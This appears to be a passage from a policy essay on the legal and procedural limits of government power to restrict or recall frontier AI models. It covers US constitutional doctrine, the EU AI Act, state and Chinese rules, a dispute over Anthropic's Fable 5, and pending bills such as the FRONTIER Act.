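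Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow a licensing system for models as an "administrative" prior restraint, one that works through a regular procedure. Much would depend on that procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because a cinema owner could wait months for judicial review. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. In a 2002 case about park permits, it held that a licensing scheme not based on the content of speech doesn't need these safeguards but still needs clear standards. Which rule applies to a model would depend on whether judges see a dangerous capability as content or as function.

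A scheme can still raise a constitutional problem even if the government calls it voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech for them. A developer that agreed to hold back a model could rely on this precedent if it showed that officials had threatened it and that releasing the model was speech.

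### What a developer is owed before it loses a model

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

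The government owes a company a fair procedure even when it acts on national security grounds. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not decide whether the projects were dangerous, and it did not require officials to reveal classified information.

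Ralls already owned the projects. A developer with paying customers and signed contracts for a hosted model can make a similar claim. The claim is weaker for a developer still waiting to release a model, because the government may argue that nobody has a right to a permission they have not yet received. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to licensing, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

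They expect the "major questions" doctrine to be a larger obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. A general licensing system for AI would be such a power, so they think Congress would have to pass a new law. A single export letter is a smaller claim of power, but regularly using such letters to decide which frontier models Americans may use would be harder to defend.

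### Questions no court has answered

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the June order on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), claiming that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the case, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

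Two earlier disputes over export licences also ended after the government changed its policy. After Bernstein's victory, the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the ruling never became binding. In the other dispute, the State Department had refused a company arms-export licences but later dropped its policy, so the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment.

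When officials lift a restriction before a judge rules, perhaps for good reasons, they keep a power whose limits nobody has tested. Courts have not decided whether using a hosted model is an export, whether weights or a model's answers are protected speech, what hearing a developer should get before a recall, or whether customers can sue when the developer prefers to negotiate. The last question could matter most, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill is reluctant to sue. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asks who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring a free-speech case.

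### Europe, the states and China

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, but the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement history to judge it by. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request to restrict or recall a model.

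Article 94 of the Act gives developers the same procedural rights as makers of other regulated products. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can act first but must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

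California and New York rely on disclosure, including published safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York's legislature first passed a version that forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Neither law lets an official block a release, which makes both much less open to abuse but of little use against a developer that discloses a serious danger and releases the model anyway.

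China comes closest to pre-approval. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for AI services that could influence public opinion. Formally, a company only has to file, but in practice it waits for the regulator to accept the filing before offering a chatbot to the public. A national standard lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, nearly all of which concern the content of answers, such as challenges to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. China's system is evidence that a government can review models before release without halting the industry, but it is also a warning, because the government uses the same procedure for censorship.

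A legal power to restrict a model's release is of little use to a government that cannot test the model. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements in areas such as controlling how models are deployed.

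### The parts of a fair procedure

A fair procedure requires criteria that are public before anyone applies them, because a developer cannot comply with a standard it has never seen. The criteria need not be numerical. A developer can work out what to test from a rule against releasing a model that gives attackers serious help they cannot get elsewhere, even if experts will disagree about some cases.

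Officials should give written reasons when they act. This commits them to one account of the danger, which they cannot easily change later, and lets a court and the public check whether the measure fits the danger. The developer also needs the evidence, including the prompts and outputs behind any alleged jailbreak. If some of the evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance can examine it on the developer's behalf, as happens in some British cases. This is better than nothing, but a poor substitute for letting the developer see it, because the lawyer may be unable to ask the developer's engineers important questions.

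A technical body should test the claim and record its opinion before the decision, or within days if the matter is urgent. Elected officials can still overrule it, since how much risk to accept is a political question, but they should have to say that they are doing so and why.

Deadlines stop officials from blocking a release by putting off a decision, and an appeal to someone outside the agency corrects the mistakes that remain. The appeal has to be quick, because a judgment in the developer's favour helps little if a newer model has already replaced the restricted one.

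Equal treatment is the hardest part to secure, because each restriction concerns one company and officials can always point to some difference between two models. A useful rule would require officials to run the same test on comparable models and publish the results. If they restricted only one of the models that failed, they would have to explain why.

The requirements on this list need not make restrictions too slow to be useful, because a government can meet most of them in advance or in parallel. It can publish criteria and staff a testing body long before it needs them, and it can write a page of reasons in an afternoon. Only the hearing necessarily slows an urgent restriction.

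### Acting first and hearing the developer afterwards

American law has long allowed officials to act before a hearing when delay is dangerous. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry this way because the owner could sue afterwards. The case for acting first is stronger with a hosted AI model, since officials can switch it back on.

An invented example shows the financial value of timing a hearing well. A 14-day shutdown order costs $20 million a day, or $280 million in total, and 30% of such orders are mistakes. A hearing would expose half of the mistakes and would not lead officials to lift any sound order.

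| Timing of the hearing | Expected loss from mistaken orders |
|---|---|
| No hearing | 30% × $280 million = $84 million |
| One day before the order takes effect | 15% × $280 million = $42 million |
| At the end of the third day | 15% × $280 million + 15% × $60 million = $51 million |

The earlier hearing saves $9 million more than the later one, but it leaves the public exposed for an extra day. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of one on that day is below

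$9 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.009%

or about one in 11,000. Officials who reasonably think the danger is greater should act first. Even then, a hearing on the third day saves $33 million compared with no hearing. An emergency is therefore a reason to postpone the hearing by a few days, and almost never a reason to do without one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains the most detailed procedure. The bipartisan bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as the last action.

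The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons help that is not publicly available, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The power to recall a model depends on the danger it poses, and the bill deals with a developer's carelessness separately, through published safety frameworks, audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. This separation avoids recalling a harmless model to punish its developer.

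| | June 12 order | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | None published | Legal duties and systemic risk | A defined catastrophic risk |
| Written reasons | A broad danger, without details | Exact grounds | Full reasons for a final order, a preliminary basis for a provisional one |
| Access to evidence | A verbal description, according to Anthropic | A chance to respond | Everything the Secretary relied on, at a hearing |
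| Technical body | CAISI, in an unclear role | AI Office and independent scientific panel | An Under Secretary for AI Security, who must be consulted but cannot veto |
| Deadline | None | None for a recall | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Appeal | Very limited | EU courts | Federal court, but only after a final order |
| Equal treatment | Applied to one company | Same duties for all covered models | Same test for all, but no duty to compare models |

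The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift any part that was no longer needed. Officials could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

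The bill's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is looser than it sounds. The bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending" one, so officials would have to show that a serious risk exists now, not that a catastrophe is near. It is also unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's main defence. Help with weapons counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours a developer whose rivals offer the same help. But the exemption for public information covers only information from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company could not use it by pointing to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

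A developer could request a hearing immediately, but the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The whole 18-day dispute over Fable 5 could have ended before then. The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, which is long enough to extract concessions from a developer, no court would ever decide whether it had been justified. This delay in judicial review is the part of the bill most vulnerable under *Freedman*, if judges treat a release as speech.

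Another provision would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This would prevent improvised orders, but only those based mainly on that risk. Lutnick instead referred to foreign military-intelligence users in his letter, and a future secretary could do the same.

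The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets of this provision.

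### The other proposals in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would address inadequate care more directly. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

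A right to go to court is of little use if the judge has no criteria to apply. Combining a duty of care with a power to block releases could also let officials block a safe model because its developer broke the duty, so the final text should allow blocking only when a model is dangerous.

A narrower bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers emergencies such as loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Developers that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu introduced the bill on July 23, days after news of the Hugging Face attack. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the rules on which companies,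 models and incidents the bill covers. Developers would therefore eventually know the criteria, but Congress would have left the most important choice to an agency. Requiring a working off switch is easier to justify than letting the government order its use, because the requirement places little burden on developers and doesn't restrict any release.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they write that their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. On September 3, Sanders's office described the bill as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

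A general pause does well on equal treatment, because officials would have no chance to favour one developer over another, but badly on known criteria. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that today's best models already meet that description, and others that they are nowhere near it. Because a violation could bring up to 20 years in prison, a developer would need to know, before training its next model, which reading the agency would adopt.
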